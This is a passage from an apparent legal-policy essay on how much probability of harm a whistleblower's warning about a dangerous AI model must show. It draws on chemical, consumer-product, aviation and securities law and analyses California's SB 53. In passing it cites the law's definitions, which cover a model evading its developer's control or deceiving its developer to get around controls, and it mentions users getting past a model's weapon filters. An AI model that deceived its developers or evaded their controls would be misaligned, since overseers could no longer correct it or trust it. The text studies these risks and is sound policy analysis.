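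*Basic* matters for AI law partly because California's SB 53 covers a catastrophic risk only if it is "material." An employee's lawyer could argue that the legislature chose a word with a settled legal meaning for uncertain events, so a small probability of a very large harm can qualify. This would help warning A considerably.

A weakness of the argument is that *Basic* concerns material facts, while SB 53 concerns material risks. A fact is material because of its effect on an investor's decision to trade, and an employee's report of a dangerous model involves no trade. Lawyers also use "material" in its ordinary sense of "more than trivial", and a California court could adopt that meaning without looking at federal securities cases. The ordinary sense might still cover a one-in-two-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths, but it would not commit the court to accepting smaller and smaller probabilities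 as the harm grows, which the lawyer needs from *Basic* in a harder case.

### When companies must report a hazard

Two federal reporting duties are closer to whistleblowing, because both require deciding when information about a danger is serious enough to report to the government.

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals to tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) defines a substantial risk as one of "considerable concern" because of both the seriousness of the effect and the fact or probability that it will occur. Under the guidance, companies should normally report within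 thirty days. The guidance binds neither EPA nor the companies.

The weight EPA gives to exposure depends on the effect. According to EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*, some effects on human health are so serious that "relatively little weight is given to exposure", and the chemical's presence on the market is sufficient evidence that people are exposed. For less serious health effects, and for environmental effects, there must be a potential for significant exposure. EPA also does not consider a chemical's economic benefits, according to its *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*.

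EPA relaxes only the exposure component of probability here. It does not ask how many people will encounter the chemical, but the company must still have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical is dangerous. In warning A, toxicity corresponds to what the model can do for someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and exposure corresponds to how many such people will try to use it. By analogy, the engineer would have to show that the released model gives real help, but she would not have to estimate the number of terrorists. This suits her position, because she can test the model but knows no more about terrorists than anyone else. The Merit Systems Protection Board seems to have reasoned similarly in the body-armour case.

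In 1993, EPA proposed to give exposure less weight the more hazardous a contaminant was. Some of the 49 companies and trade associations that commented asked for "bright lines" or complained that contamination should have to present a substantial risk, not just a speculative "may present." Since 1977, EPA has also accepted voluntary "For Your Information" submissions, which companies sometimes use when they are unsure whether their evidence supports a conclusion of substantial risk.

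The chemical law also connects this trigger to whistleblower protection. Individual officers and employees can have a duty to report, which they meet by telling a designated supervisor if the company has a proper internal procedure. The company must then tell the employee whether it sent the information to EPA and, if it did not, inform her of her "protected right" under section 23 of the Act to report directly to the agency. So a chemist who finds evidence of a very grave effect can go to the government without first proving that many people are exposed. AI models are not chemical substances, so section 23 does not protect the engineer in warning A, but it shows that Congress and EPA have been able to combine a severity-weighted trigger with whistleblower protection.

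The second duty requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers of consumer products to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Under 16 CFR 1115.12, the Commission treats a risk as severe if the possible injury is serious, likely, or both. It considers severity together with the pattern of the defect and the number of defective products sold. To judge likelihood, it considers reported injuries, who uses the product and foreseeable misuse.

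A strict reading of *Chambers* requires a danger to be both grave and likely. Because the Commission's regulation uses "or", either is enough to make a risk severe. Warning A would count as severe because the injuries would be grave, and warning D would count both for that reason and because the deaths are likely. This test is easier to apply than Wright's because it requires no multiplication. On its own it would be too generous, since many products could kill someone in a freak accident, so the Commission relies on the other factors to exclude those cases. A whistleblower law that copied only the definition of severity would lose that protection against trivial claims.

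### Present threats and distant injuries

Accepting a lower probability when the harm is greater does not change the legal requirements on timing. A statute may still require the danger to be imminent. This seems to exclude any harm that is years away, although courts have sometimes required only the threat to be imminent, not the injury.

The leading example is *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt*, which the First Circuit decided in 2006. A chemical plant had discharged mercury into the Penobscot River in Maine for years. Two environmental groups sued a former owner under the federal hazardous waste law, which lets private citizens sue if waste may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The court rejected the company's stricter reading of those words and held that a reasonable prospect of future harm was enough if the threat was near and the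 potential harm serious, even if the injury itself was not certain or would not appear soon. It upheld an order requiring the company to pay for a scientific study of the river.

Mercury in a riverbed is a present condition whose effects may take years to appear. The same is true of the released model in warning A, which an attacker could exploit tomorrow or in fifty years. Under the First Circuit's reading, the threat is imminent today even though the median date of an attack is more than a century away.

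In a 1972 pesticide case, which Wright quoted in a footnote, the D.C. Circuit interpreted "imminent hazard" by comparing the time until the harm with the time needed to prevent it. The court said it was enough that serious harm was substantially likely "during the year or two" that the agency would realistically need to finish its procedure. By this test, an AI danger eighteen months away would be imminent if a regulator needed two years to act on it, but not if the company could fix the model in a week. The test also requires a substantial likelihood of harm, so warning A would pass on timing but might still fail on probability.

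### Small probabilities in figures

Judges seldom say how small a probability can be, but some cases about the right to sue include figures. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury, and some plaintiffs have relied on an increased risk. Sturkie and Logan review these decisions up to January 2008 in *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis*. In one, people who lived near or used a national forest challenged a decision to cut back logging because it would make a catastrophic wildfire more likely. The judges held that "even a small probability" of such a drastic harm was enough.

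In a dispute over methyl bromide, a chemical that damages the ozone layer, an environmental group said that an EPA rule would give some of its members skin cancer. The court first held that a lifetime risk of one in 21 million of nonfatal skin cancer was too small. After EPA supplied better information, the court withdrew that opinion and accepted a risk estimated at either one in 129,000 or one in 200,000. A trial court later thought that a one-in-10,000 annual risk of fire from an oil or gas well would be high enough.

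Warning A's one in 200 is far above all of these figures, but it is the chance that the attack will happen at all, whereas the skin-cancer figures are the chance that one particular person will be hurt. If the 10,000 victims were spread at random over a country of 340 million, each resident's chance of dying would be about one in 6.8 million a year (0.005 × 10,000 ÷ 340,000,000), far below the odds the court accepted. The chance of the event is the better comparison for a whistleblower, because she is reporting a danger to the public and does not have to show that it will reach her.

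Some judges regretted having gone this far. Sturkie and Logan describe repeated criticism from Judge Sentelle, who had just urged his colleagues to abandon "this idea of probabilistic harm" and who became chief judge of the court in February 2008. The court had also suggested that increased risk could count, if at all, only in environmental and public health cases. An AI danger that a company presents as a cybersecurity or national security issue could fall outside that exception.

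### Carrying these tests into whistleblower law

None of these tests governs an AI company employee's retaliation claim. They determine when regulators may act, which speech prosecutors may punish, which statements investors may sue over, and what companies must report. An employee can rely on them only by analogy, which a court may reject.

The best argument for accepting it is that a whistleblower claim usually has much less at stake. In the petrol case, five judges allowed the government to force changes on an entire industry without proof that harm was probable, whereas a whistleblower claim usually requires only that one employer keep or compensate one employee. It would be odd to treat a danger as serious enough to justify national regulation but too speculative for anyone to mention safely to the regulator. An agency also depends on people inside companies to learn of such dangers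 early. If the law protects those people only once the harm is probable, the agency will often learn of the danger too late to use its power to act before then.

The whistleblower statute's wording also helps, because it uses the noun "danger" and Wright based his conclusion on what it ordinarily means to be endangered. The Senate committee's reactor engineer fits his account easily.

But Wright's method of reading statutes also supports the opposite conclusion. In a footnote, he thought it significant that Congress had not written "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment" into the fuel additives provision, as it had elsewhere when it wanted more certainty. The whistleblower provision does contain modifiers, "substantial" and "specific", so a judge who applies Wright's reasoning could conclude that Congress wanted a higher bar for employees than for EPA.

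Opponents can also point out that an employee is not a regulatory agency. EPA reached its view on lead after nearly three years, public hearings, hundreds of comments and three reports on health, and the court gave weight to its judgment. An employee may have only limited data and a strong belief. This is a good reason not to let her estimate decide what happens to a product, but protecting her disclosure does not do that. The reasonable-belief standard already requires a court to examine her evidence without deferring to her.

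The more serious difficulty is that severity is much easier to assert than probability is to check. EPA could measure lead in blood, but anyone can claim that a model might kill a hundred million people, and under literal inverse proportion that claim reduces the required probability almost to zero. Employers would face protected claims that nobody could refute. The courts that use these tests address this by demanding evidence of the hazard itself, as EPA does with chemicals, and by requiring a minimum probability, as the D.C. Circuit did when it recalled the reactor accident.

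In litigation today, the analogy mainly gives judges a reason to weigh the *Chambers* factors against one another and to read "improbable" as "far-fetched." It cannot remove the Federal Circuit's sentence denying protection to warnings about dangers that depend on improbable conditions. A legislature could override that sentence by requiring courts to consider the probability of harm together with its severity, and by stating that a danger need not be more likely than not. It would then have to say how improbable a danger can be before warnings about it lose protection, a question Wright left to the facts of each case.

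## How small a probability should count

One way to set the minimum probability for protecting a warning is to compare the public benefit when a true warning averts a disaster with the harm done by a false alarm. This gives a numerical threshold, but it is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that the harm will happen unless somebody acts. Let L be the loss if it happens, a the chance that the warning averts it, and F the cost of a false alarm. If the danger is real, protecting the warning saves a × L on average. If it is not, protecting the warning costs F. Protection therefore does more good than harm when

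p × a × L > (1 − p) × F

The right-hand side equals F − p × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + a × L) > F, and dividing by the bracket gives the break-even probability:

p* = F ÷ (F + a × L)

The required probability falls as the harm grows, as in Judge Wright's reasoning about leaded petrol. His rule did not specify the fixed level of expected harm required, which is roughly F ÷ a when p is small.

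Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs $10 million, a warning has a one-in-ten chance of averting the harm, and each life counts as $10 million. For a danger that would kill 50 people, L is $500 million and a × L is $50 million, so p* is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. For 10,000 deaths, a × L is $10 billion and p* is about 0.1%. With these values, the formula reduces to p* = 10 ÷ (10 + number of deaths).

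Warning A, the 0.5% annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, passes because its probability is five times the threshold. Warning D, the 90% chance of forty deaths among chatbot users, also passes because its probability is well above its threshold of 20%.

If a false alarm costs $1 billion instead, p* for 10,000 deaths rises to about 9% and A fails. D also fails, because its threshold rises to 96%. A passes only if F is below about $50 million, while D passes up to $360 million. D's limit is higher, even though A has the higher expected toll, because D is a false alarm in one year out of ten and A in 199 out of 200.

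The formula counts F only when the danger turns out not to be real. If a leak or an investigation does the same harm whether or not the danger is real, the condition becomes p > F ÷ (a × L). This raises the threshold for 50 deaths from 17% to 20% and hardly changes the threshold for 10,000 deaths.

The choice of period matters more. These figures cover one year, but fixing a model may remove the risk for as long as people use it. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one attack in warning A is about 9.5%, just enough for the warning to pass even when a false alarm costs $1 billion. The value of *a* also matters, and may be higher for a warning that comes before a company has built the model.

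### What a false alarm costs

Warning A gets opposite answers when F is $10 million and when it is $1 billion, so much of the dispute about lowering the bar is about the size of F.

Part of F is the harm from leaked secrets. An employee who explains why a model is dangerous may have to describe how it works or how a user can get past its filters. If a newspaper published those details, a competitor could gain years of research, or an attacker could learn the method she is warning about. The same details would do much less damage if a government agency kept them confidential. F therefore depends on who receives the report, and a legislature can reduce it by limiting what employees may disclose and to whom.

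Weak reports also take up investigators' time. One may take a few hours, but each does more harm as the number grows. If an agency could investigate 100 reports a year and received 1,000, ten of which deserved action, choosing at random would reach one of the ten on average. Sorting the reports would improve on that, but a large number of weak ones would still lower a, the chance that a warning averts harm, for every employee who reports a real danger.

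Managers may lose some authority over their staff. An employee who expects to be dismissed can raise a dire concern and then call the dismissal retaliation. A forecast of an improbable disaster suits this purpose because nothing that happens soon will disprove it. The employer can argue that it would have dismissed her anyway, but that means paying lawyers, and some managers will tolerate poor work to avoid the expense.

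None of these costs easily reaches $1 billion. The quickest way to reach that figure is to include the revenue a company loses when it delays a model. But if a regulator orders the delay, the lost revenue is a cost of the regulator's decision. Adding it to F would count it twice, once against the employee's right to speak and again against the regulator's power to act. Losses do belong in F when a public warning frightens customers or investors before anyone has checked it, because the warning itself causes them.

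### Protecting one employee and regulating a company

Advocates of a lower bar say that protecting one employee needs less proof than regulating a company, and the formula supports them. If a false alarm costs only one disputed dismissal, say $1 million, the threshold p* falls to about 2% for 50 deaths and 0.01% for 10,000.

They can also draw on *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court case about benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, reasoning that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe. The Court ruled against the agency. Justice Stevens, joined by three other justices, wrote that Congress had not meant the "mere possibility" of some worker facing some cancer risk to justify making industry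 spend hundreds of millions of dollars. That expense was part of his reason for requiring proof of a significant risk, and reinstating one engineer would cost far less.

This is an inference from the case. Stevens was interpreting a statute about safe workplaces, and he did not hold that cheaper measures need less evidence.

The comparison also weighs one employee against an industry, although a whistleblower statute covers every employee in its field. Protecting a thousand warnings at $1 million each would cost $1 billion. If each warning concerned a different danger, the benefits would grow in proportion and the probability threshold for each would not change. If they all concerned the same danger, the later ones would add costs and avert little harm. Reinstating an employee also cannot undo the disclosure of any valuable secret she has already revealed. The claim that protection is cheap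 therefore holds for jobs and for disclosures that stay confidential, but not for leaks.

### Claims of enormous harm

The formula is as open to exaggeration as Wright's inverse proportion. If an employee claims that a model could kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and a false alarm costs $10 million, p* is about one in 800 million. Raising F to $1 billion raises p* only to one in 8 million. Nobody can show that the claim is less likely than that to be true, so any sufficiently dire claim would qualify.

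Philosophers call the difficulty Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger claims magical powers and offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is a hundred happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's original version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to a warning about AI.

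Most employees who give such warnings are sincere, and they usually have more to lose by speaking than a mugger does. But the reasonable-belief requirement would not stop an insincere employee from exaggerating, since a reasonable person can believe that almost anything has a one-in-800-million chance of happening.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied to Bostrom that the more a mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. If multiplying the claimed deaths by ten cuts the probability by more than a factor of ten, the bigger claim has a smaller expected toll and the mugging fails. This reply works against someone who simply inflates the number of deaths. It works less well for dangers that can grow by themselves, such as a contagious pathogen, because an outbreak that kills ten million may not be a thousand times rarer than one that kills ten thousand.

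Some philosophers accept the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, or something close to it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that any chance, however small, can be better than a modest certain benefit if the possible outcome is good enough. One of its arguments proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more lives seems better again. Enough of these steps can make the chance arbitrarily small, and if each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must hold that, at some point, no number of extra lives can make up for a minute drop in probability. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find this easier to accept than his conclusion, and he gives further arguments for them.

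He also distrusts intuitions about small numbers. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as with a rate of one in a million. A court that dismisses a 0.5% danger as negligible may be making a similar mistake.

The steps can also lead to a terrible outcome. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a person who repeatedly accepts a 0.1% cut in his chance of survival in exchange for a life ten times as long. After 50,000 trades, his chance of survival is less than one in 10²¹, though he could have stopped with a more than 99% chance of ten billion happy years.

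Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from such cases that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues in part that each of us lives only once and makes too few gambles for the results to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so their gambles can average out even if one person's do not.

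A statute is closer to Wilkinson's case, because it covers thousands of employees over decades. If agencies received 200 independent warnings like A every year, about one of the attacks would happen each year unless prevented. But if they received a thousand independent warnings a year, each with a one-in-800-million chance of being true, a true one would arrive on average once every 800,000 years. Averaging therefore gives a legislature a practical reason to count a probability of 0.5%, and almost none to count the tiny probabilities a mugging relies on.

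### A minimum probability

A legislature could therefore set a floor on probability that applies however grave the harm. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion risk of fatal cancer, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". But if regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. These examples differ by a factor of a million, and he left the agency to choose a threshold between them. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Hey et al. report that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the limit at one in ten thousand.

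Stevens also separated the size of a risk from the strength of the evidence for it. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure more likely than not presented a significant risk, which is far easier than showing that a given worker would more likely than not die. The British appeal tribunal in *Kraus*, by contrast, required the harm itself to be more likely than not. A whistleblower law could follow Stevens by asking whether the employee reasonably believed that a significant risk existed, and by setting a low probability as the threshold for "significant".

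Stevens did not expect exact figures, but OSHA lost partly because it had made no finding on whether the risk was significant. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, or half the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. OSHA rejected the estimate instead of arguing that even this many deaths was too many.

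Any minimum probability for protecting a warning must specify whether it applies to a single act or to a series of acts. If 340 million people each took one drink a day at Stevens's one-in-a-billion risk, about 124 of them would die each year. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that it makes sense to judge the habit of wearing a seat belt, because the risk on one drive is tiny but the lifetime odds of dying in a crash are about one in a hundred. Similarly, a company could release dozens of models that each fall just below a minimum set for single releases, though their combined risk could exceed it.

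An employer could also evade a probability floor by dividing a danger into outcomes that each fall below it. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a person who ignored tiny probabilities would see no value in it. In warning A, the chance that one particular group uses the model to release one particular pathogen in one particular city is minute, and the 0.5% is the sum of all such chances. A statute would therefore have to apply its floor to the probability of at least a given amount of harm, by any route, within a stated period.

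Changes in a risk stop mattering once its probability falls below the minimum required for protection. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists this among the drawbacks of ignoring small probabilities, because someone who ignores them becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. If the minimum were one in a million, a company could let a risk grow from one in a billion to one in two million without any employee gaining protection for objecting.

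A low probability can also mean different things. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a low objective chance, like that of a lottery ticket, from a low degree of confidence that reflects uncertainty about how the world is. Its epistemic defence would permit people to ignore the second kind. That seems backwards for whistleblowing, because an investigation can reduce this uncertainty. If an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% because she doubts that the model can help an attacker, her report is an easy way to have an investigator test it, which could move the figure towards zero or well above 0.5%.

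A modest floor would affect few cases. With F at $10 million, a floor of one in a million would override the break-even formula only for claims of more than about 10 million deaths, and warning A is far above the floor. The floor also wouldn't necessarily exclude warnings about extinction. According to a summary of her work on tiny probabilities, Petra Kosonen argues that extinction risk still matters even if we ignore small probabilities, and estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut that risk by at least one in 100,000. Courts should apply the floor to the probability of the danger, not to one employee's chance of averting it, which will often be tiny, like one voter's chance of deciding an election.

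### A stated mechanism

Bostrom's mugger explains his powers by saying that he comes from the Seventh Dimension. A law could exclude claims like his by requiring the employee to state how the harm would come about and give some evidence for each step. A fair standard for that evidence would be the one Stevens applied to OSHA, which he allowed to make cautious assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. The engineer in warning A could meet that standard with test results showing which instructions the model gives and which filters fail.

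But requiring a mechanism would not by itself stop extreme claims. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) moves the mugging to a pub, where a stranger asks Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's fate, not on magic. A careful employee could likewise connect almost any decision at an AI company to extinction through a chain of individually reasonable steps. The requirement would exclude claims that rest on invented powers, but a probability floor would still be needed to deal with very long chains. The requirement would also be hard on employees who fear a system because nobody understands it well enough to say what it would do.

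### A cap on severity, and the rule for aircraft

The other remedy is to cap the number of deaths a court counts, so that the required probability stops falling once the claimed harm reaches a certain size. With a cap of 10 million deaths, a claim of 8 billion deaths would face the same threshold as a claim of 10 million, about one in a million when F is $10 million. A floor of one in a million would have the same effect at that value of F. If F were $1 billion, the cap would produce a threshold of about one in 10,000, while the floor would stay at one in a million. The cap therefore has the advantage that the threshold still depends on the cost of false alarms.

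Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, would call such a rule "timid", because past the cap no increase in the stakes can make up for even a slight loss of probability. They argue that anyone who rejects timidity must either accept a "reckless" rule, under which large enough stakes can make up for any probability, however small, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Timidity is odd as a view about the value of human lives, but it is easier to accept in employment law, where the rule determines only whether an employer may dismiss someone.

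Aviation regulators already use a capped scale. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on certifying large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out how rare a failure must be, depending on what it would do:

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
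| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it does not expect one during the combined working life of all aircraft of a given type. Catastrophic is the highest severity category, so a failure that would kill thirty people faces the same limit as one that would kill three hundred.

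In a fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a catastrophic failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would destroy one aircraft about every 333 years. At one in ten million per hour, it would destroy one about every three years. An engineer who discovered a fault of the second kind would have a serious danger to report, even though any given flight would almost certainly land safely. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit counted improbable conditions against a whistleblower, whereas the FAA requires an aircraft manufacturer to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

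AI developers work under no comparable limit, and few could calculate whether they met one. Even the FAA generally considers a purely numerical case for "extremely improbable" insufficient, because the analysis is too uncertain, and it does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crew or maintenance staff. It also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, should cause a catastrophe.

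That last rule would suit whistleblowers who have no reliable estimate of the probability. An employee could qualify by showing that one broken safeguard would be enough for disaster, for example that only one filter prevents users from getting working instructions for a weapon. A court could check this from the system's design and a few tests. The rule would need a definition of disaster, because it would protect too much if every weakness counted. Employers would also dispute whether two filters count as separate safeguards when the same trick defeats both.

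## Minimum-harm thresholds in AI laws, and the federal bill that has none

Laws about advanced AI mostly set a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability. They therefore exclude harms below that size, however likely, but do not exclude a catastrophe for being unlikely. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies such a minimum-harm threshold to whistleblower protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

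### What an employee may report under SB 53

Most of SB 53 concerns the safety information that companies must publish and the incidents they must report. Its whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of California's Labor Code. Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who takes information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act's publication and reporting rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

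The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work on a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model, will materially contribute to a disaster. According to FindLaw's text of section 1107, the disaster must meet three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
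- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts in certain ways without meaningful human oversight. Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition does not cover risks from information a model provides if people can find substantially the same information elsewhere, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, or harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute.

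These duties apply only to frontier developers, which the act defines as those that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed that threshold by late January 2026. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so others may have crossed it too.

### Covered employees

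The danger provision protects only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four such incidents. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death, injury or loss of property. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

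Nobody knows yet how many people this definition covers. LawAI notes that anyone who works on information security helps to prevent access to model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. Neither reading covers contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. The definition also does not mention former employees, who made up many of the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter.

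The limit can exclude the person who finds the danger. For example, an engineer who maintains the software for training runs might come across test results showing that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. The company can say that she is not a covered employee because her job is to keep the computers running. A colleague on the biosecurity team who found the same results would qualify.

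Employees outside the definition can still rely on section 1102.5, the general California statute that protects reports of violations. SB 53 expands what they can report under that statute by creating new rules for companies. The engineer could report that her company had published a materially misleading statement about the model's catastrophic risk, or that it had not followed its published safety framework. She would need evidence of one of these violations, and she would have none if the company had been honest about a dangerous model and had followed its framework.

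Section 1107 of SB 53 uses the four critical safety incidents to identify which employees the law covers. A covered employee can use the section's danger provision before anyone is hurt. In an investigation, the San Francisco Public Press described SB 53 as protecting workers "only after the occurrence of harm", apart from those who predict a catastrophe. That description mistakenly treats the incidents as a list of what employees may report.

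### Warnings A and D under SB 53

Warning D, which describes a 90% annual chance of forty separate deaths among a chatbot's users, did well under the federal *Chambers* factors but fails almost every step of the analysis under SB 53.

The employee who gives this warning probably works on user safety. The four kinds of critical safety incident don't clearly include a user's suicide, so she may not be a covered employee. Forty deaths are also below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Serious injuries to eleven more users would bring the total to 51, but these people come to harm one at a time, and the harm must come from a "single incident". She could argue that one faulty update to the chatbot was that incident. She would then have to show that the model did one of the things the law lists. Murder is on the list, but encouraging a suicide is normally a different offence.

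Warning A concerns a 0.5% annual chance that a released model contributes to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The engineer who gives it is a covered employee if she works on safeguards against biological weapons. The death toll is 200 times the threshold, the attack counts as a single incident, and the definition lists help with a biological weapon. She can also add up the chances of different possible attacks, because the definition covers the risk of any single incident of the required size.

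Her employer would first invoke the exclusion for public information, and could argue that the model only repeats what is in published papers. To answer that, she needs evidence that the model does something the papers cannot, such as finding the mistake in a user's failed experiment. A transcript of dangerous instructions is not enough. The most convincing evidence would be a test comparing people who had the model with people who had only a search engine.

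If she gets past that, the 0.5% risk must still be "foreseeable and material." It is foreseeable because she foresaw it from evidence, and there is a fair case that it is material in both the securities-law and ordinary senses.

The "specific and substantial danger" requirement is harder for her to meet. Any catastrophic risk under SB 53 already has consequences grave enough to be substantial. If a California court followed *Chambers*, the phrase would therefore add only requirements on likelihood and timing, where warning A is weak.

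A small change to the facts removes the engineer's protection. Suppose she believes that the model has a 0.5% annual chance of helping criminals shut down a power grid in winter, which would kill 10,000 people. The probability and death toll are the same as before, but the criminals would be directing the model, so the cyberattack would not be one "with no meaningful human oversight", and it would not involve any weapon on the list. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever its scale.

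### A threshold is not a sliding scale

A law can single out disasters without adopting severity weighting. Under a severity-weighted test, the probability required for a warning to be protected falls as the number of potential deaths rises. A minimum-harm threshold of 50 deaths excludes warnings about smaller harms and leaves the required probability for all other warnings unchanged.

With the illustrative values used earlier, in which a false alarm costs $10 million, the break-even probability is about 16% for 51 deaths and 0.1% for 10,000. SB 53 applies the same wording to both warnings, requiring the employee to show a foreseeable and material risk and a specific and substantial danger.

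The threshold can also exclude warnings of greater expected harm than those it covers. Suppose one employee reports a 90% chance of an accident that would kill 49 people, and another reports a 1% chance of one that would kill 51. The expected tolls are about 44 deaths and about half a death, but the danger provision could protect only the second employee.

Still, the threshold gives the engineer in warning A an argument, possibly the best one available. California's danger provision applies only to events such as a biological attack or an AI system escaping control, which are almost never likely in a given year. If "specific" meant that the harm had to be probable, the provision would protect hardly anyone, and a court should hesitate to conclude that the legislators intended that. The argument resembles the one about the nuclear engineer in the Senate's 1978 report. It depends on a judge's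 view of what the legislators intended, because nothing in the text lowers the required probability as the toll rises.

### Criticisms of the threshold

LawAI considers the threshold unprecedented in laws that protect reports of danger, and contrasts it with New York's statute, which it says covers significant harm to even one person. It also says that calculating whether a risk meets the threshold is hard, especially for AI risks, which are new and uncertain, and expects this to discourage employees from coming forward. An employee may be confident that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it would kill 30 people or 300.

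An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a risk of more than 50 casualties, not proof that they would occur. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the difficulty when she said in the *Public Press* investigation that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage would follow. Someone who thought a pathogen would probably infect a dozen people, but had a one-in-ten chance of starting a larger outbreak, could base a report on the larger outbreak. The threshold is a bigger problem for dangers that could harm only a limited number of people, such as an AI system that controls machinery in a plant with 45 workers.

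The requirement that harm come from a single incident probably excludes more cases than the minimum amount of harm does. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times. Harm from a widely used product is usually spread out in this way, and so is fraud. If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, losses would total $2 billion, but a company could argue that these were a million separate incidents.

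Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that companies litigate phrases like these. Each one gives an employer another reason to argue that the employee was never protected, and the employee bears the burden of the delay while the question is settled. She also notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, has no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because Dodd-Frank mainly concerns reports of violations, which are easier to identify without a threshold than dangers are.

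She also criticises the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful, she writes, but they damaged people's health for decades. The exclusion could soon matter for AI, since the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

Like most whistleblower laws, SB 53 requires employees to show more than a good-faith belief, so Luskin's complaint about this requirement is less persuasive.

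### Reasons for the narrow scope

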